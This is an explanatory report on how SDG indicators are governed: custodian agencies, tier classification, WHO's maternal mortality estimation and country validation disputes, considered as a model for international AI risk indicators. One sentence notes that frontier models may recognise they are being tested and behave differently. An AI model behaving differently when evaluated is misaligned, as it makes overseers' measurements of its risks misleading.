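# Custodian agencies and maturity tiers: could AI risk indicators be organised like the SDG indicators?

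## What are SDG indicators, custodian agencies and tiers?

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for 2030, on subjects from poverty and health to climate change. All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted them in September 2015 as part of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The goals are divided into 169 narrower commitments, called targets. The UN measures progress on each target with statistics called SDG indicators, of which there are about 230. Every indicator has a custodian agency, an international organisation that is responsible for the method, compiles the data and reports the global figure. Every indicator also has a tier, a grade for how mature its method is and how many countries produce the data.

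Governments now also want comparable measures of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but they have no settled process for producing them. Could international indicators of AI risk work like the SDG indicators, with a named custodian for each measure and a public grade for its maturity? That depends on the details of the SDG system, starting with how its goals are turned into measurable indicators.

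### From a goal to a number

Goal 3 is to ensure healthy lives and well-being for people of all ages, which cannot be measured as it stands. Target 3.1 covers one part of it, which is to reduce maternal deaths worldwide to fewer than 70 for every 100,000 live births by 2030. The target's first indicator, 3.1.1, is the maternal mortality ratio, and its custodian is the World Health Organization (WHO). The ratio was 197 in 2023, down from 228 in 2015 and 328 in 2000, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division (2026). To reach the target, the ratio would have to fall by 14.8 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030, compared with 2.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2023.

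The figure of 197 is based on a long technical document that statisticians call metadata, the published text that defines an indicator and describes its method, sources and limits. WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) for this indicator defines a maternal death as one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its treatment produced or made worse. It excludes deaths from unintentional and incidental causes. If one country stopped counting at 30 days and another at a year, their figures could differ even if childbirth were equally dangerous in both.

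A common definition does not settle the matter, because many countries fail to register some deaths or record the wrong cause. A plain count would flatter the countries with the worst records. WHO and its four partner organisations therefore begin with a proportion. They estimate PM, the share of all deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that are maternal, and then calculate

MMR = PM × (D / B) × 100,000

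where MMR is the maternal mortality ratio, D is the number of deaths from all causes among women of those ages and B is the number of live births. Take an invented country with 20,000 such deaths, 5 per cent of them maternal, and 500,000 births. It has 1,000 maternal deaths and a ratio of 200.

For countries with little or no usable data on PM, the agencies use a statistical model to predict it from national income per head, the fertility rate, the proportion of births with a skilled attendant, and the pattern in the surrounding region. The result is called a modelled estimate, a figure that an agency calculates where national data are missing or not comparable. WHO publishes its estimates with an 80 per cent uncertainty interval. For 2020 the global ratio was 223, with an interval from 202 to 255. One of the best-known SDG statistics is therefore a carefully documented estimate and not a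 count, which matters for any comparison that treats the SDG indicators as hard numbers that AI measurement fails to match.

### Who does what

The General Assembly, where all member states sit, set the goals and targets. The Statistical Commission, the UN body of chief statisticians, approves the indicators and any change to them. Between the Commission's sessions, the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) does the detailed work of choosing, classifying and revising the indicators. Its members are national statistical offices, the government bodies that produce official statistics. International agencies attend only as observers.

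Having countries lead the group was new. International agencies had led the equivalent group under the Millennium Development Goals, which the SDGs replaced in 2015. The change gave countries more of a stake in the result but left the agencies unsure of their place, and the IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) openly describes the tensions that followed. For next time, the group recommends spelling out what "country-led" means at each stage, since choosing an indicator, producing the data, checking them and reporting the global figure are different jobs.

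Custodian agencies do the continuous work on the indicators, and some indicators have several custodians. For example, WHO and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, share the indicator on births attended by skilled health personnel. Under the IAEG-SDGs' *Guidelines on Data Flows and Global Data Reporting for Sustainable Development Goals* (2018), agencies that share an indicator should still have a lead custodian with a contact person for countries. As minimum metadata, custodians have to give the sources, definitions, and methods of collection and computation, and explain how they adjust national figures to make them comparable.

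The data come mostly from countries. The national statistical office coordinates the supply, though the figures may come from elsewhere in government, often a health ministry in the case of maternal deaths. Under the draft resolution that the UN Statistical Commission (2017) submitted for adoption, international organisations should base the global review on data from national statistical systems. Where those data are missing, they should consult the country before publishing a modelled estimate. The draft describes the framework as a "voluntary and country-led instrument", so a country that does not report breaks no rule. Countries may also add their own indicators, and the Commission has acknowledged that the global ones will not suit every national context.

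### The three tiers

The IAEG-SDGs introduced the tiers in 2016 to keep track of which indicators were ready for use. The criteria are these:

- Tier I: the concept is clear, an internationally established methodology and standards exist, and countries regularly produce data. The data must come from at least 50 per cent of countries, and cover at least 50 per cent of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant.
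- Tier II: the concept is clear and an internationally established methodology and standards exist, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
- Tier III: no internationally established methodology or standards exist yet, though work to develop or test them is under way or planned.

The step from Tier III to Tier II thus depends on method, and the step from Tier II to Tier I depends on coverage, the share of countries and of population for which an indicator has data. A single region that fails on either share keeps an indicator out of Tier I, however good the data are elsewhere. For example, if one country in a region of ten holds 70 per cent of the people and only that country reports, the region passes on population but fails on countries. If six of the smaller countries report instead, the region probably passes on countries but fails on population.

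The tiers give limited information. Tier II includes both indicators that narrowly miss the threshold and indicators for which hardly any country has data. The criterion for method is international agreement, which is some evidence of quality but does not show how large the errors are. Tiers also do not reflect whether outcomes are improving, so maternal mortality could rise every year without changing the tier of indicator 3.1.1.

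According to the IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026), all indicators are equally important, and the tiers serve only to help plan implementation worldwide. A country's own data may not match an indicator's global tier, and countries can draw up their own tier classifications. As of 30 March 2026, there were 165 indicators in Tier I and 61 in Tier II, with another 8 whose components fall into different tiers. Tier III has been empty since 2020.

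### How the framework was built, 2015 to 2017

Diplomats wrote the targets, and statisticians then had to find indicators to fit them. Between 2012 and 2015 the statisticians offered advice, including 29 technical notes for the working group that drafted the goals, but much of it had no formal role in the decisions. Once governments had agreed the targets, nobody could reopen them to make them easier to measure. The IAEG-SDGs traces several of the framework's later difficulties to this gap between political ambition and what statisticians could do. Only about 30 per cent of the targets include a number to reach, so target 3.1, which sets a figure of 70, is one of the easy cases.

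In December 2014 the diplomats leading the negotiations asked for a preliminary list of indicators by March 2015. Statisticians compiled 304 provisional indicators from proposals by experts at international agencies, and the statistical offices of 70 countries rapidly assessed them. The Commission created the IAEG-SDGs in March 2015 and asked for a complete framework by March 2016. The group first met in June 2015, nine months before the deadline.

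From August to December 2015 the group ran three open consultations and received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. It originally hoped for one indicator per target, but many of the 169 targets combine several aims that no single statistic could cover. The group also faced political pressure. Some members had instructions from their governments to oppose indicators on sensitive subjects, and custodian agencies sometimes went to national ministries to seek support for indicators whose methods the group doubted. The group reports that this pressure eased as people got used to working together.

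The Commission accepted the result in March 2016 as a "good practical starting point", in the words of the *Briefing note on the work of Statistical Commission* (2016) from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). The proposal listed 241 indicators. There were 230 different ones, according to a UN background paper, because nine appear under two or three targets. Many had no agreed method. The UN adopted these anyway and marked them as Tier III, rather than leaving them out until someone had worked out how to measure them. That choice is probably the most interesting feature of the system for AI, where many of the things governments would like to track have no agreed measure.

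After another year of refinement, the Commission agreed the framework in March 2017. ECOSOC adopted it on 7 June in *Work of the Statistical Commission pertaining to the 2030 Agenda* (2017), and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 6 July in a resolution of the same title (2017). The Commission was to refine the framework every year and hold comprehensive reviews in 2020 and 2025, when indicators could be replaced, revised, added or deleted.

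### Why governments want comparable measures of AI

By analogy, an AI risk indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly, by a stated method, to show how a risk from AI or a safeguard against it is changing. Many candidates concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators often score these models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves, a complication that most official statistics do not face.

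The case for shared measures starts from what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN set up in 2025, calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. Regular indicators cannot remove the dilemma, but a series started early would show a trend sooner than a study commissioned after the harm. The Panel cites one finding of roughly this kind, that the length of certain software tasks which leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

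Most governments also cannot check such findings. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and evaluation methods are underdeveloped. Announcing the Panel's report, the United Nations (2026) said governments were making consequential decisions on evidence that changes quickly and often conflicts. A health ministry that doubts WHO's figure for maternal deaths can check its own registers, but few ministries have data of their own on a frontier model's capacity for harm.

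Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. One may try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation, while the other tests it as an ordinary user would. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, have been working on problems like this since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute describes their common ground in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree on principles familiar to statisticians, including that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty.

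The Network's members have not agreed on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. The IAEG-SDGs faced a similar problem and adopted a single metadata template for all its indicators, although this comparison is an inference that UK AISI does not make. The members are also unsure how much evaluators should disclose, because a full account of the method could help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability. WHO can publish every step of its maternal mortality calculation without putting anyone at risk, but an evaluator who has found a way to get hazardous biological knowledge out of a model may have good reason not to publish the method.

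## What does a custodian agency do, and what happens when a country disagrees with it?

Under the Millennium Development Goals, responsibility for an indicator was often implicit. The SDG framework sets out a custodian's responsibilities in paragraph 28 of the IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2016). The four main ones are to collect data from countries, compile them into internationally comparable figures, promote international standards and strengthen national statistical capacity. Each year, the custodian consults national statistical systems about estimates and adjustments, calculates regional and global aggregates, sends them with the metadata to the UN Statistics Division, and drafts the storyline for the annual progress report. It also coordinates further development of the indicator with countries and other agencies.

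Paragraph 28 does not list separate qualifications for custodians, but they are to collect data "under existing mandates and through reporting mechanisms". An organisation therefore needs some standing to ask governments for data before it takes on an indicator. WHO has that standing in health, because member states already report causes of death to it every year. A university would not, even if it had a better method, and few bodies would in a field as new as AI. The group named "possible" custodians for each indicator and invited agencies to volunteer where it had none, but nobody could oblige an agency to accept.

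### Indicator 3.1.1, from death certificate to global figure

WHO estimates the maternal mortality ratio with UNICEF, the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), the World Bank Group and the UN Population Division. Fifteen outside experts, including an official from India's National Statistics Office, advise the five agencies. The agencies' latest estimates, published in WHO's *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025), cover 195 countries and territories.

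The agencies start by gathering whatever national evidence exists. For this round they had 5,727 country-years of data, each covering one country for one year, going back to 1985. Civil registration, the official recording of births and deaths, supplied 54 per cent of them. Household surveys, in which interviewers ask relatives about women who have died, supplied 22 per cent. Civil registration supplied 1,386 of the 1,870 country-years for Europe and Northern America, but only 92 of the 1,063 for sub-Saharan Africa, where surveys supplied 915.

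The agencies measure the usability of a country's death register by multiplying the proportion of deaths registered by the proportion of those with a well-defined cause. The result must exceed 60 per cent. A country that registers 80 per cent of deaths and gives a well-defined cause for 70 per cent of them scores 56 per cent, so the agencies exclude its register data for that year.

Custodians in other fields may receive less data. UN-Water's *Roles and responsibilities SDG monitoring and reporting*, which covers the water and sanitation indicators, lets countries decide how much detail to share, as long as they provide at least one national aggregate per indicator. A custodian that receives only that number can do little to check how the country arrived at it.

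### Why the two figures differ

The agencies then correct the registers, so the international figure can differ from the national one. A doctor may certify a maternal death as something else, or record an unrelated death as maternal. A register's sensitivity is the proportion of true maternal deaths it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the proportion of other deaths it classifies correctly. The agencies estimate from their model that registers identify 71.4 per cent of maternal deaths.

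Suppose an invented country has 500,000 live births a year and its register lists 100 maternal deaths. Its statistical office publishes a ratio of 20 deaths per 100,000 live births. If the register never labels other deaths as maternal, the agencies divide 100 by 0.714, get 140 deaths and publish a ratio of 28, using the same death certificates.

The correction can also lower a country's figure. Suppose the same country has only 20 maternal deaths, and its register wrongly labels one in a thousand of the other deaths as maternal. The register then catches about 14 of the 20 and adds about 10 false ones. The country reports 24, and the agencies have to cut its figure by about 18 per cent. Countries with very low maternal mortality are the most likely to need this correction, because a few mislabelled deaths can outnumber the maternal deaths that the register misses.

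Countries therefore have reason to dispute which sensitivity the agencies apply. Some countries have checked their registers against medical files, police records and other sources, and the agencies use those studies to calculate a correction for each of them. They apply the global estimates to every other country with usable registers. The agencies have 656 country-years of such studies, including 387 from Europe and Northern America and none from sub-Saharan Africa. If a statistical office believes its doctors certify deaths better than average but has no study to show it, the agencies still use the global estimates.

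The agencies correct survey data more crudely. They add 10 per cent for deaths early in pregnancy that the survey might have missed. Some surveys count every death during or soon after pregnancy, whatever the cause. The agencies reduce those counts by 10 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 15 per cent in other low- and middle-income countries, to remove deaths from accidents and unrelated illness. WHO describes these percentages as historical assumptions and says that the group will examine the evidence for them in future rounds.

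In the last step, the agencies use a statistical model to calculate an expected ratio for each country and year from national income and the other predictors, then multiply it by a factor that moves the result towards the country's own data. The estimate follows those data closely when they are plentiful and precise, but when there are none, the factor stays near 1 and the predictors determine the trend. For example, if a country has a single survey covering 2005 to 2012, its estimates after 2012 depend on the predictors.

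The estimates can be very uncertain. Nigeria's ratio for 2023 is 993, with an 80 per cent interval from 718 to 1,540. A hypothetical Nigerian ministry figure of 750 would be about a quarter below that estimate but still within the agencies' interval. WHO accepts that its estimates may differ from official national statistics, because it designs them to be comparable between countries and because governments may use other rigorous methods.

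### Consultation, aggregation and publication

Between October and December 2024, the agencies held official consultations in which governments reviewed the preliminary estimates. Some countries supplied data that the agencies did not have, which the agencies added to the model. Countries often use this stage to submit the studies that qualify them for their own correction.

National data can also replace a UN figure. The model normally uses the Population Division's estimates of total deaths among women aged 15 to 49. Those estimates looked improbable for Australia in 2022 and for Luxembourg over a longer period, so the agencies, on the Division's advice, used the two countries' own registers instead.

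The agencies then calculate totals for the world and for six sets of regions, because WHO, UNICEF, UNFPA, the World Bank, the Population Division and the SDG framework all divide the world differently. Each new round of estimates replaces the previous one for every year back to 2000, and WHO warns readers not to interpret a difference between rounds as a trend. A country's past figures may change slightly even if it has sent no new data, because new data from one country can shift the estimates for others. An official who has to explain such a change to a minister may reasonably want to know who made it and why.

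### How the early disputes arose

Plain counts make countries with poor records look better than they are, which is a strong argument for letting custodians alter national figures. The main objection is about control. Many statistical offices told the IAEG-SDGs that they could see little of how agencies modified their data before release. This led to discrepancies between national and global figures, weaker trust in SDG reporting, and arguments over who owns a country's statistics.

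The UN's rules on estimates had also changed. The IAEG-SDGs' 2018 guidelines on data flows quote a 2006 ECOSOC resolution that told agencies to avoid imputing statistics unless they had specific country data for a reliable imputation and had consulted the country. An estimate of maternal mortality for a country with no data would fail the first condition. The General Assembly's 2017 resolution, however, accepts modelled estimates for such a country after consultation. Consultation therefore mattered much more than before, but at first there was no agreed procedure for it.

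Meanwhile the agencies had lost the leading position they held under the Millennium Development Goals. When the group met in Geneva in November 2016, the first two days were open only to member governments, according to the *Daily report for 15–18 November 2016* (2016) from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). For the other two days, 34 international organisations joined, alongside 46 countries and 41 non-governmental organisations. IISD also reported that the UN Statistics Division described the custodian's role as receiving national data, making them comparable and preparing them for the global database. Some agencies felt that others misunderstood their mandates, and an organisation that had spent decades developing a method might understandably find this description rather incomplete.

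The same shift in control led to the struggle over which indicators to adopt, in which governments instructed members of the group and agencies lobbied ministries. Once the indicators were in place, the argument moved to the data. The IAEG-SDGs insisted that agencies be open about modelled figures and that countries validate them. Some agencies and countries could not agree, which occasionally led to an impasse over publication. The group's review of the decade reports that the two sides resolved most of the problems in later years. It does not count the impasses or name the countries, so it is hard to judge how serious they were.

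### One month to object

The 2018 guidelines were the main attempt at a settlement. They are recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. A custodian that wants to adjust or estimate a country's figure chooses the method on scientific grounds alone, shows the country its sources and likely errors, and invites the national contact person to comment within one month. Three things can happen next:

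- The country agrees, and the figure goes into the UN's global SDG database.
- The country does not reply, even after a reminder. The custodian treats this as agreement and the figure goes in.
- The country objects and gives its reasons. The two sides look for a solution, and if they find none, the country's figure stays out of the database. The custodian may still use it to calculate the regional and global totals.

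The third outcome is a good compromise because a government can stop the UN from displaying a number it rejects but cannot remove its people from the world total. Nigeria had about 75,000 of the estimated 260,000 maternal deaths in 2023, or 28.7 per cent. If it objected and the agencies had to leave out its estimate, the global figure would be seriously misleading, but the guidelines would let them keep the estimate in the total.

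This works because there are so many countries. If only one withheld its figure, anyone could estimate it by subtracting the others from the total, but with 195 countries that would do little harm. An AI risk indicator might have data from only five or six developers, and a published total could then reveal a commercially sensitive figure that one of them had refused to release. This is an inference from the rule, which the IAEG-SDGs wrote with countries in mind.

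The second outcome is more troubling. The IAEG-SDGs found that countries' responses to validation requests varied, and its explanations include unclear requests, a shortage of specialists, too little time, and outdated or invalid mailing lists. Because silence counts as agreement, a country could "agree" to an estimate it never received. The rule is reasonable, since without a deadline any office could block a figure by not replying. But the lack of an objection is weak evidence that anyone in the country checked the figure.

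Governments have more power over data from outside the official system, such as figures from academics or private organisations. The custodian must reach consensus with the national statistical office before using them for that country. If the office does not agree, the figure again stays out of the database but may count towards the totals. Under the guidelines, both sides should consider the data provider's independence and use of scientific methods, and also respect the country's ownership of SDG monitoring. These considerations can conflict when the independent figure is less flattering than the official one.

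*The Ups and Downs of Tiers*, a civil-society briefing (Adams and Judd, 2018), reports that countries at the Statistical Commission's March 2018 session wanted regular consultation on each indicator and more time for feedback. The Commission welcomed the guidelines as an initial step and asked for criteria to implement them that considered the time and money the procedures would require from both sides.

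The IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2018) contains the 26 criteria, which members of the group and of the agencies' own coordinating committee drafted together. Under these criteria, agencies should use official national data wherever the data meet the agreed definitions, let countries review figures before release, and explain any discrepancy between the national and international figures. Countries should send custodians enough information about their methods to make an adjustment possible. The review should take place within a "reasonable time frame", but the criteria don't set a number of days. When a country and an agency disagree, they should continue a dialogue that gives priority to scientific rigour and comparability.

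These documents made the procedure clearer, and the group reports that collaboration has improved since. It still describes consultation as uneven and says that both agencies and countries need to do more.

### Shared indicators and orphans

When several agencies share an indicator, a country may have to answer the same question more than once. Under the 2018 criteria, only designated custodians may ask countries for data on an SDG indicator, and joint custodians should collect the data by common means, such as a single questionnaire. Partner agencies that reuse the figures should take identical data from the global database, so that UN reports do not give different numbers for the same thing. The maternal mortality group goes further, and its five agencies produce a single set of country estimates. Progress has been slower elsewhere, and in 2026 the IAEG-SDGs still found overlapping and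 uncoordinated requests from different agencies.

At the other extreme, some indicators have no agency that wants them. The group calls these orphans. An orphan in Tier III cannot move up, because it has no custodian to submit the work plan for developing a method and later the documents for a higher tier. In April 2018, Adams and Judd counted three orphans under Goal 1, on poverty. They warned that dropping them could leave the UN without a measure of poverty in its several dimensions, which governments had committed to in 2015.

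By December 2018, 44 indicators remained in Tier III, and the IAEG-SDGs expected only about 20 to remain by the following March. Almost half of those 20 either had no custodian or had stalled in development. The group had warned in 2016 that it might refine or remove an indicator without a custodian at the 2020 or 2025 review. For the 2020 review, it added that if it deleted a stalled indicator that was the only one for its target, it would propose a replacement.

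The lack of a custodian is therefore a different problem from the lack of a method, although both kept indicators in the lowest tier. More research can produce a method, but a custodian has to be an organisation that is willing to do the work for years and that governments will answer.

### When a custodian closes or loses support

Neither the guidelines nor the criteria include a procedure for replacing a custodian that closes, merges with another agency or loses a major member. The closest rule is the one the group wrote for orphans, indicators that had never had a custodian. An indicator that lost its custodian would presumably fall under this rule and could then be revised or removed at the next review.

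Closing one agency can also weaken another agency's indicators, because custodians depend on one another's data. The maternal mortality estimates use births and deaths from the Population Division, national income from the World Bank, a database on birth attendance that WHO and UNICEF run jointly, and estimates of HIV deaths from UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV and AIDS.

HIV-related deaths made up less than 1 per cent of maternal deaths in 2023, but in a country with a large HIV epidemic, errors in the UNAIDS figures would distort the maternal figure by much more than that share suggests. This is because the model uses the UNAIDS figures twice. It counts a small proportion of HIV deaths among women aged 15 to 49 as maternal, and it subtracts all HIV deaths from the total before applying the maternal share to the remainder. Suppose a country has 150 births a year for every 1,000 women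 of that age, and 10 per cent of their deaths from causes other than HIV are maternal. If the HIV figure were 1,000 too high, the model would add about 15 maternal deaths in the first step and lose 100 in the second. Its expected total, before any adjustment towards the country's own data, would be about 85 too low.

The 2025 estimates also lost support from the United States. According to WHO, funding from the US Agency for International Development and technical advice from an adviser at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were provided only before 20 January 2025. WHO gives no reason, but on that day a new US administration took office and ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO. The agencies published the estimates a few months later. The other funder was WHO's own reproductive health department. Most of the work was already done by January, so the completion of this round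 is little evidence about the next.

WHO publishes the full database and the code for the models, so another organisation with the right statisticians could rerun the estimates. The group that produces them has also changed before, though only by adding members. WHO and UNICEF produced the 1996 estimates by themselves, UNFPA and the World Bank joined in later rounds, and the Population Division had joined by 2014. An organisation that took over from WHO would still need governments to send it their death records and to reply when it asked them to check the results.

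## How did indicators move between tiers, and what did a higher tier show?

In November 2016, four months before the Statistical Commission agreed the final framework, Tier III was the largest tier, with 88 of the 230 indicators. By March 2020 it was empty, and by March 2026 seven in ten indicators were in Tier I. The counts below come from IAEG-SDGs classification sheets and annual reports, except those for 2020 and 2021, which come from United Nations documents.

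| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 81 | 57 | 88 | 4 | 230 |
| December 2017 | 93 | 66 | 68 | 5 | 232 |
| December 2018 | 101 | 81 | 44 | 6 | 232 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| December 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 | 231 |
| November 2021 | 136 | 91 | 0 | 4 | 231 |
| December 2023 | 157 | 66 | 0 | 8 | 231 |
| March 2026 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

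Indicator 4.1.1, the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, is one of the mixed indicators. In the IAEG-SDGs' December 2023 sheet, it is in Tier I for the end of primary and of lower secondary school, but in Tier II for grades 2 and 3.

Until 2020, most indicators that changed tier were leaving Tier III, and Tier II grew from 57 indicators to 97 as custodians settled their methods. Since then, Tier II has shrunk to 61 and Tier I has grown from 130 to 165, mainly because more countries have sent data.

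Indicators can also move down, though few have. In its data reviews for 2018, the IAEG-SDGs promoted eight indicators from Tier II to Tier I and demoted two. It promoted 15 and demoted three in 2019, and promoted nine and demoted one in 2020, according to United Nations figures. That makes 32 promotions and six demotions in three years. In 2024, only four indicators qualified for promotion, according to IISD's *IAEG-SDGs Updates on 2025 Review of Global Indicator Framework*.

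### What a custodian has to submit

The custodian of a Tier III indicator began with a work plan, which gave dates for finishing the method and starting to collect data. When it thought the method was ready, it asked the IAEG-SDGs to reclassify the indicator and sent its documents at least a month before the meeting. From March 2017 the documents had to meet four criteria, which Gennari et al. listed in a paper for the 2019 World Statistics Congress:

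- National statistical systems took part in developing the method.
- The custodian tested it in at least five countries, with at least one in each region.
- The custodian can explain how the method became an international standard.
- The metadata are complete and follow the UN's template.

The national statistical offices in the group made the decision. If they refused a request, they told the custodian what work remained. At the October 2019 meeting in Addis Ababa, they considered seven Tier III indicators and promoted six. The group met twice in person that year and cleared other requests online. It now considers tiers once a year, at a meeting in the last quarter, and its latest changes went to the Statistical Commission for approval the following March.

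Indicator 10.7.2, on countries' migration policies, is an example of the work involved. Its custodians, the UN Population Division and the International Organization for Migration, held 11 consultations with almost 300 participants between February 2016 and June 2018. They decided to collect the data through a survey that the UN already sent to governments. They then ran a pilot in 30 countries, and ten of them, spread across the regions, sent feedback. In November 2018 the group moved the indicator to Tier II.

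To promote an indicator from Tier II to Tier I, the group checks, region by region, how many countries have data in the global SDG database and what share of the population they represent. It requires no further evidence about the method.

Pietro Gennari was chief statistician of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a custodian of many indicators, so his paper gives a custodian's view of the process, and a fairly critical one. According to Gennari et al., pilots required large investments, especially where a country needed new survey tools, and the IAEG-SDGs left custodians to organise them alone. Countries were often reluctant to take part because pilots meant extra work for them too. An indicator with a sound method could therefore stay in Tier III until its agency found five governments willing to take part.

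The group began reclassifying indicators in 2016 without written rules, and the rules it issued a year later were stricter than its earlier practice. Gennari et al. conclude that many indicators promoted in the early phase might have failed under the later rules. Two Tier II indicators may therefore have met different standards, which the published tier did not show.

The criterion on international standards also overlapped with the work of many UN agencies, whose governing bodies of member states already approve statistical methods in their own fields. If one of those bodies has approved a method, it is unclear what the IAEG-SDGs adds by examining it again, or which decision would count if the two disagreed. Gennari et al. wanted the group to settle this.

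### Why 85 per cent coverage may not be enough

Because an indicator must meet the Tier I threshold in every region, its global coverage can be misleading. Take an invented indicator for a world of 200 countries in four regions:

| Region | Countries | Countries with data | Share of countries | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 96% | 95% |
| B | 50 | 47 | 94% | 97% |
| C | 60 | 57 | 95% | 96% |
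| D | 40 | 18 | 45% | 67% |
| World | 200 | 170 | 85% | 94% |

Region D needs 20 countries to reach 50 per cent and has 18, so the indicator stays in Tier II. Two more countries there, however small, would lift it to Tier I.

Now suppose a different indicator has data from exactly half the countries in each region, and those countries have half of each region's people. It has data from 100 countries instead of 170, but it is in Tier I. The Tier II indicator would be much better for estimating a world total. The rule makes more sense as a safeguard for region D, since without it a custodian could reach high global coverage while neglecting the countries where data are hardest to collect.

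The rule applies only to regions where the indicator is relevant. If the group decided that the invented indicator was not relevant to region D, coverage in the remaining regions would be 152 of 160 countries, and the indicator would move straight to Tier I without anyone collecting more data.

### How Tier III emptied

Tier III shrank by 20 indicators in the year to December 2017 and by 24 in each of the next two years. Most of them left because the group approved a method for them. In 2018 the group promoted 25 Tier III indicators or parts of indicators, six at its April meeting, 14 at its November meeting and five online.

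Some targets were due in 2020, too soon to wait for this. The Statistical Commission asked whether existing statistics could stand in for unfinished indicators, and in February 2019 the group released substitutes for nine of them, as IISD reported.

By December 2019, 20 indicators remained in Tier III. Three were close to approval, and the other 17 had stalled or had no custodian. The IAEG-SDGs dealt with those 17 in the 2020 comprehensive review, when it deleted five indicators entirely. Under its criteria, it considered deletion only for Tier III indicators whose development had failed, so the five must have been among the 17, and it must have replaced or revised the other 12.

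Of the 88 indicators in Tier III in November 2016, about 71 gained an agreed method, 12 were replaced or revised and five disappeared. These figures come from subtracting the published counts and are approximate because the framework changed slightly in 2017. Roughly four in five of the indicators therefore obtained a method within three and a half years. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to start an AI scheme with unfinished measures, although some custodians had a long head start. The World Tourism Organization, for example, had worked on measuring sustainable tourism for about 25 years.

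The replacements are harder to count as successes. Indicator 12.a.1 was meant to track support to developing countries for research on sustainable consumption and production. The review replaced it with renewable energy capacity in developing countries, in watts per person, which was also its new indicator for target 7.b. A wind farm raises that figure whether a foreign donor or a local company paid for it. The new indicator may well be useful, but it doesn't measure support for research, and the tier counts don't distinguish replacing an indicator from finding a way to measure the original one.

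Tier III also stayed empty because the group stopped admitting anything to it. Proposals for the 2020 review had to have an agreed method and available data, and the 2025 review kept that rule. When the group wanted a broader measure of support to developing countries than official aid, but its members disagreed about the method, it set up a working group to develop the measure outside the framework and bring it back when it was ready. An AI scheme that admitted immature indicators and labelled them as such would be copying the SDG framework's 2016 practice, which the IAEG-SDGs has since changed.

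### Conflict deaths and sustainable agriculture

Indicator 16.1.2, the number of conflict-related deaths per 100,000 people, began in Tier III. Its custodian is the UN human rights office, OHCHR. Civil society organisations helped get it into the framework, and the IAEG-SDGs counts it among the difficult but essential indicators that their involvement made possible.

A method for this indicator has to settle questions that a death register does not answer, such as whether to count only people killed by weapons or also those who die because the fighting has closed a hospital. It also has to set how much evidence is needed to count a death when witnesses have fled and each side blames the other. Agreement on such points used to take many years, and the IAEG-SDGs cites the new methods for recording conflict deaths as an example of how the SDGs sped up the work. The indicator is not among those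 that the 2020 review replaced or deleted, so it left Tier III because the group accepted its method.

The indicator on conflict-related deaths moved to Tier II. The obstacle to Tier I is now coverage, and the Tier I rule suits this indicator badly. Most countries have no armed conflict in a given year, and it is debatable whether a country at peace has missing data or a value of zero. In a country at war, the statistical office may have stopped working, and the government may be responsible for some of the deaths it would have to report. UN missions and human rights monitors keep their own casualty records, but the rule refers to data that countries produce, so OHCHR could in principle publish a careful global figure from those records while the indicator remained in Tier II. The IAEG-SDGs lists sensitive subjects and indicators that do not apply in some countries among the general causes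 of data gaps, and Goal 16, which includes this indicator, is one of the goals with the least data on trends.

The difficulty with indicator 2.4.1, the proportion of farmland under productive and sustainable agriculture, is the word "sustainable". One national statistician told researchers that a ministry official had objected to her office's figures on the subject. She could think of ten ways to measure it, but he wanted none of them. He later admitted that he could not express what he wanted in numbers, and suggested that perhaps there should be no number.

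FAO, the custodian, divided the idea into 11 sub-indicators on the economic, environmental and social sides of farming, among them profitability, soil degradation, pesticide use and wages. The national figure depends on the weakest of them. If 90 per cent of a country's farmland is acceptable on profitability, 80 per cent on soil and 40 per cent on water use, and no other sub-indicator is lower, the country's figure is 40 per cent. This prevents a country from offsetting exhausted groundwater with high profits, but one badly measured sub-indicator can determine the result.

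The method requires detailed data on individual farms, usually from a farm survey. In its review of the decade, the IAEG-SDGs says that many indicators with numerous sub-indicators or new survey requirements still have data gaps or rely on proxies, even though their methods were eventually agreed. In 2020 the group also changed the sub-indicator on practices that support biodiversity but kept the indicator's name and number.

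In December 2023, almost four years after Tier III emptied, indicator 2.4.1 was still in Tier II, so at least one region where it was relevant had fallen short of the Tier I threshold. According to the United Nations, the global database held data for 213 of the 231 indicators in November 2021. The other 18 had an accepted method but no data in the database.

### What a higher tier does not certify

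The most obvious thing the tiers leave out is accuracy. The maternal mortality ratio is in Tier I, although the estimate for Nigeria is very uncertain. A minister there would be wrong to take Tier I to mean that the national figure was precise, and would learn more from the published uncertainty interval.

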